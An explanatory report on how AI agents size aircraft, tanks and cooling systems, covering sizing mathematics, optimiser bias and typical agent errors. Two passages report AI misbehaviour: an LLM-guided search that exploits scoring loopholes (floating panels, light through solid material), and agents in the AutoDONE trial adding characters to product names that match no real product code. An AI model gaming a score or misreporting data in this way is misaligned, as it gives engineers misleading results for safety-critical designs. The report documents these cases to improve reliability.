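# Safety and reliability of AI agents in first-order engineering sizing for aerospace and other safety-critical systems

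## What first-order sizing is and what an AI agent does in it

First-order sizing is the early calculation that sets the main quantities of a machine or structure from a short list of requirements, simple physics and data on past designs. These quantities include take-off mass, wing area and engine power for an aircraft, wall thickness for a pressure tank, and coolant flow and pump size for a reactor's cooling loop. Engineers have long done this work by hand, in spreadsheets and with small programs. Research groups and companies now also give parts of it to AI agents, which are language models that operate engineering software step by step.

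Most sizing work starts from a few stated requirements and a much larger number of assumptions that a person or program must supply. *Multi-Domain Physics-Based MDO of Multirotor UAVs* (2026) presents AeroEval, a program that sizes drones from three answers: the payload mass, how the user will transport the drone (backpack, car boot or industrial vehicle), and the mission role with a priority such as endurance or low mass. Its solver takes 57 parameters, and AeroEval sets the others by rule, including the thrust margin and assumptions about battery chemistry.

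The main quantities also depend on one another, so an engineer cannot work them out one at a time. In *Controllability-Informed Distributed Electric Propulsion Aircraft Design Using Probabilistic Attainable Moment Sets* (2026), a study of electric aircraft with hydrogen fuel cells, the sizing program recalculates take-off mass, fuel mass, installed power, tank length and wing position until they agree. A heavier aircraft needs more power and fuel, which make it heavier again. Engineers call the total mass gained per unit of fixed mass added the growth factor. Simple methods can be accurate for aircraft close to known designs. After calibration against the ATR 72-500, a regional airliner, the same program reproduces that aircraft's take-off and empty mass within 0.5 per cent. Because the developers tuned the program to this aircraft, the close match is little evidence of accuracy on a hydrogen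 aircraft that nobody has built.

### Design stages and the cost of a late change

Sizing belongs to conceptual design, when a team decides what kind of machine to build and roughly how big it must be. In preliminary design, the team settles the architecture and confirms that the major systems fit and work together. In detailed design, it defines every part precisely enough for a factory to make it. In certification, a public authority examines the evidence that the design meets published safety rules. An airliner must be certified before it can carry passengers. Production follows, though tooling and long-lead orders often start earlier.

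Di Pietro, of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, places concept design in Pre-Phase A and Phase A of a NASA project, preliminary design in Phase B and detailed design in Phase C. Di Pietro calls concept work "as much an investigation of requirements as of design". The requirements change during sizing, and engineers repeat the calculation many times with different inputs.

The French company Beyond Aero is partway through this sequence with a hydrogen-electric business jet. It has completed its Preliminary Design Review, the formal check that closes preliminary design, and is moving into detailed design. It is seeking certification under CS-25 and Part 25, the large-aeroplane rules of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration. Aviation Week's *Beyond Aero's Hydrogen-Electric Six-Seater Inches Toward First Flight* gives 2029 as the target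 for a first flight. The team therefore has years in which it can base other decisions on a number it chose in conceptual design.

Early numbers are cheap to change at first and expensive later because more and more work depends on them. During conceptual design, a new wing area means another run of the sizing program. After detailed design, it means new drawings, stress analyses, tooling and evidence for the certification authority. NASA's systems engineering guidance says that life-cycle costs tend to get "locked in" early in design and development. A chart in a presentation published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, shows most of the cost locked in as early as concept design, though the chart is a conceptual illustration and not a measurement. The money is committed at that point but spent later, so the cost of a bad early number may not appear for a long time.

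### Load, allowable, safety factor and margin

A bookshelf illustrates the vocabulary. The load is the weight it is expected to carry, say 40 kg of books. If the shelf breaks at 120 kg, its safety factor, which is its strength divided by the expected load, is 3. If the design rules require a safety factor of at least 2, the shelf may carry at most 60 kg, and this limit is the allowable. (For metal parts, engineers usually state the allowable as a stress, or force per unit area.) The margin is the strength beyond what the rules require. A 40 kg load requires a strength of at least 80 kg, so this shelf has a margin of 40 kg. Designers keep margins of mass and power in the same way.

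A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Whether a part is a hazard depends on its strength, where it sits, and what happens when it fails. An overloaded shelf is a hazard to a child sleeping under it, but in an empty garage its collapse would damage only the books. To certify the shelf, an outside inspector would examine the calculation and a load test and rule that the shelf meets the code.

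The US rule for large helicopters, eCFR's *§ 29.301 Loads*, defines limit loads as the maximum loads expected in service and ultimate loads as limit loads multiplied by prescribed factors of safety. For large aeroplanes, CustomsMobile's *§ 25.303* reproduces a 1970 rule that sets the factor at 1.5 unless another rule specifies otherwise. These rules multiply the load by the factor, while the bookshelf example divided the strength by it, but the requirement is the same.

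A sizing calculation that underestimates the limit load by one third uses up the whole safety factor of 1.5. If the calculation gives 100 kilonewtons and the true figure is 150, a part with exactly the required strength has no margin left the first time the aircraft meets its true limit load. The factor was also meant to cover variation in materials, workmanship and use.

### How an AI agent works

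A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that generates text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. *DUCTILE* (Pradas Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) explains the mechanism for mechanical engineers. The model processes its context window, which holds its instructions, the user's request and the text generated so far, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling rule picks one, and the software adds it to the window and repeats the process. Because of the sampling, the same request can produce different answers on different runs, whereas a deterministic tool, such as a stress solver or a materials database, always gives the same output for the same input.

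An agent is a language model with access to tools. Pradas Gómez and colleagues adopt the increasingly common definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model writes the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format, and the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the context window. The model then uses the result to choose the next step. The loop ends when the model judges the task done or reaches a limit on time or cost.

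In *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (2025), a user asks an agent for the stress in a part under a load of 100 newtons. The agent calls a series of finite-element tools, which divide the part into many small pieces and compute the stress in each. It loads the geometry, applies the boundary conditions (where the part is held and where the force acts), runs the solver and reports the answer. A second agent can then vary the design and call the first to evaluate each variant, with no person in between. The request, as worded, gives the size of the force but not where the part is held, so somebody has to decide that, and the stress depends heavily on the choice.

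Longer requests have the same gaps. *Engineering.ai* (2025) gives a sample task that asks for a small drone wing in a named aluminium alloy, with a span of 200 mm and a chord (front-to-back width) of 100 mm. The wing must weigh as little as possible and have a safety factor above 1.5 under cruise, manoeuvre, gust and landing loads. The request gives neither the drone's mass nor the strength of the gust, and the safety factor can't be properly assessed without both.

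### Three ways to produce a number

An agent can produce a figure by recalling it, writing code to compute it, or running an established engineering program. Sizing a thin-walled cylindrical gas tank illustrates how the risks differ. For a tank with a radius of 0.5 m, an internal pressure of 2 MPa and a metal with an allowable stress of 200 MPa, the textbook formula t = pr/σ (pressure times radius divided by allowable stress) gives a wall thickness of 5 mm.

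When the model answers from memory, it generates a value such as "5 mm" the same way it generates any other text. It may write out the formula and working first, which helps, but the arithmetic is still generated text. A reviewer has no program to rerun and often no source to look up. The danger is greatest with values that don't come from a formula, such as the strength of a particular alloy at a particular temperature or a pump's catalogue data.

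If the model writes a short script instead, the computer does the arithmetic and a reviewer can read every line, but the model still chooses the formula and the inputs. If the metal breaks at 400 megapascals and the script uses that value instead of the allowable stress, it returns a wall thickness of 2.5 mm, half of what is required, without a warning.

The developers of an established program have tested its physics against known cases. In *MAS-Aviary*, a project that Ezemba, McComb and Tucker published on GitHub in 2026 under the account name cmudrc, agents operate Aviary, NASA's aircraft design program, through nine tools, including ones for setting the aircraft's parameters, validating them, running the simulation and checking the constraints. In nuclear engineering, *AutoSAM* (2026) describes an agent that writes input files for SAM, an Argonne National Laboratory program that models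 the flow of coolant and heat through a reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses SAM in licensing work. With programs of this quality, most of the remaining risk lies in the inputs, because a solver will compute the stresses for a mistyped pressure just as accurately as for the right one.

In practice, answers tend to mix all three. An agent may run a well-tested solver with a material strength recalled from memory, then convert the result with its own script. A reviewer therefore needs to know where each input came from, as well as whether the solver was validated.

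### Agents at work in 2026

Beyond Aero unveiled its own agent system, AeroAI, in November 2026. According to Corporate Jet Investor's *Beyond Aero using agentic AI to speed aircraft development* (2026), AeroAI's agents trace what each design change affects and draft analyses for the company's 80 engineers to review. A set of agents called Sentinel checks every change to the 3D model, a requirement or a test result against the project's documents and the applicable EASA rules. The company claims that AeroAI shortens analysis cycles from months to days. It also aims for Sentinel to map the effects of a change in under 24 hours, though this is a target and not a measured result. Its co-founder, Valentin Chomel, puts the industry average at 17 days.

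Chomel divides the system into two parts. The deterministic part covers sourcing information against certification requirements, exploring flight-test data and releasing documents. The other part, design exploration, is nearest to sizing and can make errors. Chomel told Corporate Jet Investor that in a complex schematic "a plus Z could become a minus Z" if a reference point is wrong. Z is a position along one axis, commonly the vertical one. A tank half a metre above the reference plane would then appear half a metre below it. The tank's mass and the aircraft's total mass would still be right, so a check on total mass would pass even though the calculated centre of gravity was wrong.

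As a safeguard, Beyond Aero requires a named, accountable engineer to review, approve and sign every output, and does not let the AI validate or release anything by itself. The signature establishes who is responsible for the number, but the engineer can catch a flipped sign only by going back to the reference point.

A trial in nuclear engineering shows in more detail what can go wrong. *Autonomous Design Optimization for Nuclear Energy (AutoDONE)* (Sinha Roy, 2026) describes a trial at Idaho National Laboratory of a system that selects commercial equipment for power plants from requirements such as flow rate and pressure rise. The test case was a cooling loop with one pump, one valve and one heat exchanger, small enough for a person to check by hand. Search agents looked for a pump in a small local catalogue and for a valve and heat exchanger on the web. An optimisation agent discarded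 combinations that broke a physical limit and ranked the rest by annual operating cost. A person chose one of the top three, and the software simulated ten years of operation 1,000 times.

The loop needed a pump with a head (the height to which it can raise the fluid) of about 150 feet. The top-ranked pump had a minimum head of more than 300 feet, and the other two were the wrong type. Sinha Roy lists limits that rule out pumps with too little head, but none that rule out pumps with too much. The valve and heat exchanger were more suitable, but the agents had added characters to the product names that match no real product code. Sinha Roy also checked the costs manually and found them significantly too low, and attributes this to a probable error in the prompts and calculation logic rather than to invention by the model.

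AutoDONE correctly flagged all three combinations for low data quality, which matters for sizing. The agents had not found complete specifications and had filled the gaps with assumptions. AutoDONE's ranking also penalises designs that rely on values the model estimated. Sinha Roy projects that the finished system would cut the time from conceptual to final design from three months to two weeks, but the proof of concept has not yet been validated on a real system.

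Commercial products are also appearing, so far mostly outside aerospace. P-1 AI (2026), a Californian start-up, describes its agent Archie as working at the level of a junior mechanical and electrical engineer. Its partners to date build cooling and power equipment for data centres, and in July 2026 the company expected its first aerospace and defence partnerships to begin later that year. *Bridging the Engineering Talent Gap with AI* is by Eremenko, P-1 AI's chief executive, and Srivastava, chief digital officer of Daikin Applied Americas, which is piloting Archie. They acknowledge that the agent sometimes makes mistakes, as human engineers do, and advise that a human engineer review and sign off every design or analysis it produces, particularly in regulated industries. Both companies have a stake in Archie's success, so the acknowledgement of errors is more credible than the comparison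 with a junior engineer.

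## How a sizing calculation works and how an error grows in it

To make a first estimate of an aircraft's take-off mass, an engineer divides it into three parts: payload and crew, fuel, and the empty aircraft with its structure, engines and equipment. The requirements give the payload and crew in kilograms. The other two depend on how big the aircraft turns out to be, so the engineer estimates each as a fraction of the take-off mass W₀:

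W₀ = (payload + crew) + fuel fraction × W₀ + empty fraction × W₀

Collecting the W₀ terms on one side gives the mass equation:

W₀ = (payload + crew) / (1 − fuel fraction − empty fraction)

Suppose the payload and crew come to 1,000 kg, the fuel fraction is 0.25 and the empty fraction is 0.55. That leaves a share of 0.20 for payload and crew, so the take-off mass is 1,000 / 0.20 = 5,000 kg. If the empty fraction is really 0.60, the share falls to 0.15 and the take-off mass becomes 6,667 kg. An error of five percentage points in the empty fraction changes the take-off mass by a third because the calculation divides by the remaining share, and five points is a quarter of that share.

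### Sensitivity and the growth factor

The sensitivity of a result is how much it changes when one input changes slightly. Differentiating the mass equation with respect to the empty fraction gives W₀ / (1 − fuel fraction − empty fraction), and the sensitivity to the fuel fraction is the same. In the example this is 5,000 / 0.20 = 25,000 kg, or 250 kg for each percentage point. An increase of five points adds 1,667 kg, more than the 1,250 kg calculated from the sensitivity, because the curve steepens as the denominator shrinks. A sensitivity calculated at the starting point therefore understates the effect of a large upward error in either fraction.

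Differentiating the aircraft's total mass with respect to the payload gives the growth factor, 1 / (1 − fuel fraction − empty fraction). This is 5 in the example, so one extra kilogram of equipment makes the resized aircraft 5 kg heavier.

*The Aircraft Mass Growth and Reduction Factor* (Scholz, 2024) presents the same formula with values for the types that make up 90 per cent of the passenger fleet. The growth factor averages 4.2 for subsonic airliners and is 3.1 for the short-range ATR 72, 6.2 for the Airbus A380 and 15.6 for the supersonic Concorde. Underestimating the empty fraction by one percentage point therefore makes the take-off mass about 3 per cent too low for an aircraft like the ATR 72 and about 16 per cent too low for one like Concorde. The same error by an agent is far more serious on a long-range or supersonic design.

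The growth factor applies only while the team can still resize the wing, engines and tanks. Once their sizes are fixed, each extra kilogram means a kilogram less payload or fuel.

### Where the fuel fraction comes from

For a jet in cruise, the fuel fraction comes from the Breguet range equation:

fuel fraction = 1 − e^(−R/B), where B = E × V / (c × g)

R is the distance flown, e is the constant of about 2.718, E is the lift-to-drag ratio, and V is the cruise speed. The specific fuel consumption c is the mass of fuel the engines burn per second for each newton of thrust, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². B combines E, V, c and g into a single distance that measures how efficiently the aircraft flies.

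The equation follows from a balance of forces. In level flight the lift equals the weight, so the drag is the weight divided by E. The thrust equals the drag, and the engines burn fuel in proportion to the thrust. The aircraft therefore loses weight at a rate proportional to its weight, so its weight decays exponentially, which is why e appears in the equation.

For an aircraft with a lift-to-drag ratio of 15, a speed of 200 m/s and a specific fuel consumption of 16 milligrams per newton-second, B is about 19,100 km. A flight of 5,500 km then needs a fuel fraction of 0.25, the value in the mass example. A real estimate also includes fuel for take-off, climb and reserves. If the lift-to-drag ratio is 10 per cent lower, at 13.5, the fuel fraction rises to 0.274 and the take-off mass increases by 13 per cent, from 5,000 kg to about 5,670 kg.

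In the same example, if nobody notices the error in the empty fraction, the team builds a 5,000 kg aircraft expecting it to weigh 2,750 kg empty, but its actual empty weight is 3,000 kg. With full payload it can carry only 1,000 kg of fuel instead of 1,250 kg, and its range drops from 5,500 km to about 4,300 km.

### Why the calculation runs in a loop

The mass equation gives an answer in one step only when both fractions are constants. In a real design they depend on the take-off mass, which is the unknown. A program therefore guesses a mass, sizes the structure, engines and fuel for it, adds up the parts and uses the total as the next guess. It stops when the total agrees with the guess.

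*Systematic design methodology for development and flight testing* (2018) describes the sizing of a delivery drone with wings and four rotors. The designers first assumed a total mass of 15 kg. Their detailed drawing then showed that the drone weighed more than 11 kg without its 6 kg payload, so 15 kg was impossible. They repeated the calculations with new guesses until the assumed and calculated masses agreed at 18.5 kg. *FAST* (2025), a sizing program for aircraft with conventional or electric propulsion, uses two nested loops. The inner loop sizes the airframe and propulsion system. The outer loop simulates the mission, calculates the energy it needs, resizes the fuel or batteries and starts again with the new weight.

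In the 5,000 kg example, each pass computes 1,000 kg plus 0.80 times the last guess. Starting from 4,000 kg, the program gets 4,200, then 4,360, then 4,488 kg, and each pass removes a fifth of the remaining error. After ten passes it is still 107 kg short. A program that starts from a low guess and stops too soon underestimates the aircraft's weight. The size of the last step is a poor measure of the remaining error, which in this example is four times as large.

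The loop settles only if each kilogram added to the guess requires less than one further kilogram of structure, engines and fuel or batteries. Otherwise, the mass grows on every pass. *Multi-Domain Physics-Based MDO of Multirotor UAVs* states this condition for its drone-sizing program, AeroEval. The program treats the mass as converged when two successive values differ by less than a gram, and it stops and raises a flag if the mass exceeds 150 kg. A loop can also jump back and forth between two answers, because battery cells and catalogue motors come in whole units and a small change in mass can add or remove one. AeroEval damps this by moving the battery capacity only halfway towards its new value on each pass.

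If the fuel and empty fractions add up to 1 or more, no take-off mass satisfies the equation. A script that applies the formula anyway returns a meaningless result, such as minus 50,000 kg when the fractions add up to 1.02. Battery aircraft reach this limit quickly. *Enumerating the technological viability and climate impact of jet electrification* (2025) estimates the batteries that 47 aircraft models would need to fly 200 nautical miles (370 km), at 300 watt-hours per kilogram. For the 33-seat Dornier 328, the batteries alone would weigh 18,896 kg, which is more than the aircraft's maximum take-off weight of 15,660 kg, and that limit also has to include the structure and passengers.

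AeroEval can return a converged design for a shorter flight than the user requested, which is harder to notice than a negative mass or a runaway loop. When a design cannot stay in the air for the requested time, the program shortens the mission, giving up only if the flight time would have to go below 5 per cent of the request. A user who asked for 30 minutes could get a converged design for 12 minutes. An agent that reads only the take-off mass and the convergence status would then pass on a result that is correct only for the shorter mission, so it also needs to compare the flight time in the output with the one in the request.

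### A pressure vessel sized with the wrong strength

Errors in strength behave differently from errors in mass. One example is a cylindrical gas tank that operates at 400 °C and is made of Ti-6Al-4V, a common titanium alloy. The tank has a radius of 0.5 m and an internal pressure of 3 MPa, and the rules require a safety factor of 1.5 on yield, the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently.

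The pressure pushes the two lengthwise halves of the cylinder apart with a force of p × 2r per metre of length, where p is the pressure and r the radius. The wall holds them together along the two lines where they meet, with a force of σ × 2t per metre, where σ is the stress in the wall and t its thickness. Setting the two forces equal gives σ = pr/t. Replacing σ with the allowable stress, here the yield strength divided by 1.5, gives the earlier formula for the thinnest acceptable wall, t = pr / allowable.

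Pradas Gómez and colleagues use two yield strengths for this alloy to illustrate why agents need tools. Asked for the strength at 400 °C, a model answering from memory gives 880 MPa, which is the room-temperature value. A model that queries a materials database gives 620 MPa. Both numbers are illustrative and should not be used for design.

| | With the room-temperature strength | With the strength at 400 °C |
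|---|---|---|
| Yield strength used | 880 MPa | 620 MPa |
| Allowable stress | 587 MPa | 413 MPa |
| Wall thickness | 2.56 mm | 3.63 mm |
| Wall mass per metre of length | 35.6 kg | 50.5 kg |
| True safety factor at 400 °C | 1.06 | 1.50 |

The arithmetic in both columns is correct. In the first column, the wall stress is 587 MPa and the hot metal yields at 620 MPa, so the true safety factor is 620 / 587, or about 1.06. A pressure 6 per cent above the design value would deform the tank permanently.

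US rules for transport aeroplanes require designers to consider the effects of temperature on material design values wherever those effects are significant within the operating envelope (eCFR). In this case, the rule helps only if someone takes the tank's operating temperature into account when choosing the strength value. A reviewer who looks up the alloy will find a value near 880 MPa in a reputable source, because that is the alloy's correct strength at a different temperature.

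### Errors that come to light and errors that stay hidden

Engineers find a mass error when they weigh the vehicle, and often earlier, when detailed drawings allow a better estimate, as they did for the delivery drone. The error may be expensive to fix by then, but the measured weight does not depend on the sizing program's assumptions.

The strength error has the opposite effect. It makes the tank 15 kg lighter per metre of length, which looks like an improvement. In the aircraft of the first example, which has a growth factor of 5, a one-metre tank with this error makes the resized aircraft about 75 kg lighter. Weighing the finished tank does not reveal the error, because the tank weighs what the drawings predict. Engineers call such an error unconservative because it makes a design look safer or lighter than it is.

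Even a pressure test can fail to reveal the error. At room temperature the thin wall does have a strength of 880 MPa, so the tank would pass a cold test at 1.4 times its design pressure. To reproduce the hot condition, where the strength is only 620 MPa, the test pressure has to be raised by a factor of 880 / 620, and the person who sets it needs to know the hot strength. Otherwise the error stays hidden until the tank carries its full pressure while hot.

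Herbst (1968), in *Hypothesis on Weight Growth During the Development Stage of Aircraft*, tries to explain why nearly all aircraft gain weight during development. He assumes that engineers discover and strengthen every part they estimated too light, because it cannot carry the specified loads, but discover only some of the parts that are heavier than necessary. Correcting an overweight part late removes only some of the excess weight it caused. With a growth factor of 5, landing gear estimated 100 kg too heavy makes the initial design 500 kg heavier. Removing the 100 kg at the end leaves 400 kg in the rest of the aircraft.

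The first half of that argument holds only if the stress check uses correct data. The thin tank passes its check because the sizing and the check use the same wrong strength. When an agent sizes a part and then verifies it with the values already in its context window, the check can catch arithmetic errors but not a wrong input.

Whether an error is noticed also depends on the software. Pradas Gómez and colleagues studied a delivery of engine load data that differed in four ways from the previous one, and listed how each difference would affect a conventional script. A new file format would need a new parser. Nodes named "right" and "left" instead of "starboard" and "port" would make the structural analysis fail. But the script would treat loads in imperial units as metric, and would accept forces that lacked a required correction factor of 1.04. Those two errors are silent because the calculation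 finishes and gives a plausible result. The missing 4 per cent correction is harder to spot, because a mistake in units usually changes a load enough for an experienced engineer to notice.

### How an optimiser selects for errors

Sizing programs and agents usually compare many candidates and keep the best, so they are more likely to select a design whose errors make it look better than it is. Suppose 100 tank designs all truly weigh 50 kg, and a model estimates each with an independent random error of typically 2 kg, as often too high as too low. The design with the lowest estimate will appear to weigh about 45 kg, because choosing the minimum selects the largest underestimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even when the estimates are unbiased. The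 gap between the estimate and the true value grows with the number of candidates and the size of the errors.

In engineering, errors are also largest in the designs that a search tends to select. Many programs replace a slow simulation with a surrogate, a fast model fitted to earlier simulation results. In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), Yeh fitted surrogates to simulations of a power-electronics module, used them to search for better layer thicknesses, and then simulated 13 of the selected designs in full. The surrogates predicted warping to within 0.5 per cent on average, but they underpredicted stress in the ceramic layer by about 26 per cent for the designs chosen for their lowest predicted stress in that layer. More than two thirds of the best designs had at least one thickness at the edge of the permitted range, where the training data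 were sparsest.

Adding the new simulations to the training data and repeating the search cut the error to about 10 per cent, but the search still found no design with a stress below the lowest in the original data. The stress figures are approximate, because refining the simulation mesh changed them by up to 16 per cent on some designs.

Testing a surrogate on data held back from training doesn't remove the problem, because those data come from the same region as the training data. *HFORD* (2026), a study of tiny inductors on microchips, uses the term "optimization illusion" for a design that meets its target in the surrogate's predictions but misses it in full simulation, even though the surrogate was accurate on the held-back data.

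*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on wings for flight near the speed of sound. A search could call a surrogate that takes about a second per wing, or a flow simulation that takes about 30 processor-core hours. One method searched using only the surrogate, then simulated the 32 wings that scored best. The simulation could evaluate the wing it finally recommended in none of ten runs at the lowest of three lift settings, and in four and five runs at the other two. A related method fed each simulation result back into the search, and the simulation could evaluate its final wing in six, ten and ten runs. A failed simulation leaves the designer with nothing to support the wing's predicted performance, though it doesn't prove that the wing is physically impossible.

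Yang and colleagues also gave the task to AI agents, which could write their own analysis code. In one run, an extra predictor the agent had built became about 12 per cent too optimistic, while the supplied surrogate stayed within 0.5 per cent. In another, the agent found that predictions were too high and added a penalty for wings far from the known data. Its best simulated lift-to-drag ratio then rose slightly, from 33.15 to 33.40. Agents can introduce this kind of error or correct for it, and only the slow simulation showed which had happened.

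An optimiser will also exploit gaps in the model's physics. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes a search in which a language model wrote and revised programs that generate solar-panel structures, with each structure scored by its energy yield over a day. The first search found designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in mid-air because the score did not require anything to hold them up. After the researchers added a check that every panel connects to the ground, the search produced slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels, which let light pass through solid material in the simulation. Once the researchers had closed both loopholes, the best design beat an earlier human design with the same panel area by 2.9 per cent.

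The model of the titanium tank has the same kind of loophole. If the materials table lists one strength per alloy, moving the tank next to a hot engine doesn't reduce its calculated strength. An optimiser set to shorten the pipes may well put it there.

### Combining uncertain inputs

Every input to a sizing calculation is uncertain, even when nobody has made a mistake. To combine the uncertainties, an engineer first multiplies each one by the sensitivity of the result to that input. In the mass example, suppose the fuel fraction and the empty fraction each have a standard uncertainty (a typical error, stated as a standard deviation) of two percentage points. Each point changes the take-off mass by 250 kg, so each fraction contributes 500 kg to the uncertainty in that mass.

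If the two errors are independent, one may be high while the other is low, so they can partly cancel. The engineer therefore adds their squares and takes the square root, which gives √(500² + 500²) = 707 kg. ISOBudgets' *How do you combine multiple sources to get the combined standard uncertainty* quotes this root-sum-square rule from the international guide to measurement uncertainty.

If the errors share a cause, they may not cancel at all. In the hydrogen aircraft of *Controllability-Informed Distributed Electric Propulsion Aircraft Design Using Probabilistic Attainable Moment Sets*, the tank sits behind the cabin, so the fuselage length depends on how much hydrogen the aircraft carries. A tank that turns out longer than planned would add structure and drag at the same time, pushing up both the empty fraction and the fuel fraction. When two errors move together in this way, their contributions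 simply add, to 1,000 kg. The general formula for two inputs covers both cases:

u² = u₁² + u₂² + 2ρu₁u₂

Here u is the combined uncertainty, u₁ and u₂ are the two contributions in kilograms, and ρ is their correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always move together. A negative correlation makes u smaller. For instance, a longer, thinner wing lowers drag but usually weighs more. The assumption of independence matters more when there are more inputs. Ten contributions of 100 kg each combine to 316 kg if independent and to 1,000 kg if they all have the same cause.

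These formulas are linear approximations of a nonlinear mass equation. If both fractions are two percentage points too low, the true take-off mass is 6,250 kg, which is 1,250 kg above the estimate. If both are two points too high, it is 4,167 kg, only 833 kg below. Because the error is larger when the fractions are too low, engineers often draw thousands of random input sets and run the full calculation on each.

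The hydrogen aircraft study uses such sampling to find the probability that a design lacks control power. It multiplies the predicted effect of each control surface by its own random factor and treats the factors as uncorrelated. But the same aerodynamics program predicts all of these effects. If it overestimates them all for the same reason, the true probability of lacking control power could be higher than the calculated one.

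A language model that supplies several inputs from memory is also a shared source of error. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of using a room-temperature strength for a hot tank, and the same chance for the tank's bolts and for its brackets. All three parts would be too weak in one design out of 1,000 if the errors were independent, but in one out of ten if they all followed from the agent overlooking the operating temperature.

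## The mistakes agents make in sizing and how to recognise them

When an agent gets a size wrong, it has usually started from a wrong input, left out a requirement or picked a formula that does not fit the case, and then calculated correctly. A reviewer who only rechecks the arithmetic will miss most of these errors.

### Where the errors lie

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) provided early evidence of this with EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks in nine fields, including structures, mechanical systems and analogue circuits. A model returned its reasoning and a finished design, which a program simulated and checked against the requirements. The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed in 34 per cent of attempts. The researchers then labelled the errors in three models' failed answers. Missing engineering knowledge and broken constraints together made up roughly 55 to 67 per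 cent of these errors, and pure computation errors made up at most 9 per cent.

Newer models have replaced all of those and succeed more often, but their errors are still mostly of the same kind. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on turning written descriptions of mechanisms, such as pendulums and simple vehicles, into code for a simulation program. It compared each result with an expert's version, both part by part and in its simulated motion. The table gives results for 1,000 test cases with rigid bodies.

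| Model | Simulation ran | Fully correct | Ran but was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.7% | 91.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.9% | 86.0% | 12.9% |
| Average of the eight best open-weight models | 90.1% | 73.0% | 17.1% |

Claude Opus 4.8 produced about 3 simulations that failed to run and about 83 that ran but contained an error. It nearly always chose the right types of part and connected them correctly, and its errors were in details such as positions, masses and joint settings. The descriptions in this test included almost everything the model needed, whereas a sizing request usually leaves much more unspecified.

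Crashes are still common when a model has to write commands for specialised software without help. In *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were asked to write complete scripts for SAP2000, a structural analysis program. Neither modelled any of the ten building frames correctly in any trial. Many scripts had syntax errors, which do little harm because they stop the program.

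Current models are good at recalling engineering principles, reading documents and finding other people's mistakes. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) puts the leading models near expert level on questions from nine engineering fields, although language models graded the answers. Gerstmayr and colleagues report that the best commercial model they tested exposed about as many human errors in the task descriptions and reference solutions as it made itself.

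However, a model's ability to read drawings is a poor guide to its ability to design. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on construction drawings for bridges and tunnels. GPT-6 Astra answered 93 to 95 per cent of questions about the drawings correctly, but when it had to adapt a drawing to new dimensions, it got only 48 per cent of the changed values right.

### Wrong constants, units and signs

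When a model recalls a constant, it tends to give the value that appears most often with the words in the request, even though that value may apply to different conditions. The room-temperature strength used for the hot titanium tank is one example. Agents can make the same mistake with batteries. Suppose a cell stores 300 watt-hours per kilogram, while the pack, with its casing, wiring and cooling, stores 200. An aircraft that needs 60 kilowatt-hours then needs a 300 kg pack, but an agent that uses the cell figure will calculate 200 kg.

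An agent may use a number that looks right because it is correct in a different context. Reviewers can usually recognise this mistake because the agent doesn't state the source, the temperature, or whether the figure applies to a battery cell or a pack. They should treat any strength, efficiency or energy density given without these details as unverified, even if it looks familiar.

Unit errors happen when a tool accepts a number without units and the agent has the wrong quantity in mind. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 306 tasks in professional engineering software. In one failed run, the agent defined a load as a pressure where the task called for a force. Suppose a task calls for a force of 1,000 newtons on a pad 20 mm square. If the agent enters a pressure of 1,000 pascals instead, the solver applies only 0.4 newtons. The stresses come out 2,500 times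 too low, so the part passes easily.

The quickest way to find this error is to sum the forces at the supports, which must balance the applied load. If they add up to 0.4 newtons, the load is wrong. In another failed run, a drawing lost its scale when the agent imported it into a second program. Measuring one known dimension after each transfer would reveal the error.

Sign and position errors are harder to see because every magnitude may be correct, as in Beyond Aero's example of a plus Z that becomes a minus Z. In a similar case from Gerstmayr and colleagues, models had to stand a table on the floor, with the table's reference point at the centre of its top. The correct height for that point is the leg length plus half the thickness of the top. Many models used only the leg length, which put the feet below the floor.

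A picture of the assembly shows this, and so does calculating the height of one foot. To catch a wrong sign on a load or a mass, a reviewer can make a small change and check which way the result moves. For example, moving a tank towards the tail must move the centre of gravity towards the tail. Repeating a run can also reveal mistakes. In the study of building frames, the models produced inconsistent geometry for the same frame across runs.

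### Formulas outside their range and borrowed solutions

A formula still returns a number when its assumptions no longer hold. The tank formula t = pr/σ assumes a wall so thin that the stress is nearly the same all the way through. That is reasonable for a tank with a radius of 0.5 m and a wall of a few millimetres. For a hydraulic tube with an inner radius of 10 mm and a 5 mm wall, the formula gives a stress of 2 times the pressure, but the exact solution for thick walls gives a stress at the inner surface of 2.6 times the pressure, which is 30 per cent higher.

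Checking the calculated wall thickness against the thin-wall assumption reveals the mistake. Engineers commonly treat a wall as thin when its thickness is less than about a tenth of the radius, and this wall is half the radius thick.

*Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case. The paper's system estimates the probability that a structural part will fail when its loads and strengths are uncertain. Agents built on Google's open Gemma 4 models extract the problem from a written description, choose a method and write the code, then a deterministic program runs the code. The system also reports the probability as a reliability index, which is higher for safer parts. An index of 2 means a failure probability of about 2.3 per cent, and 3 means about 0.13 per cent.

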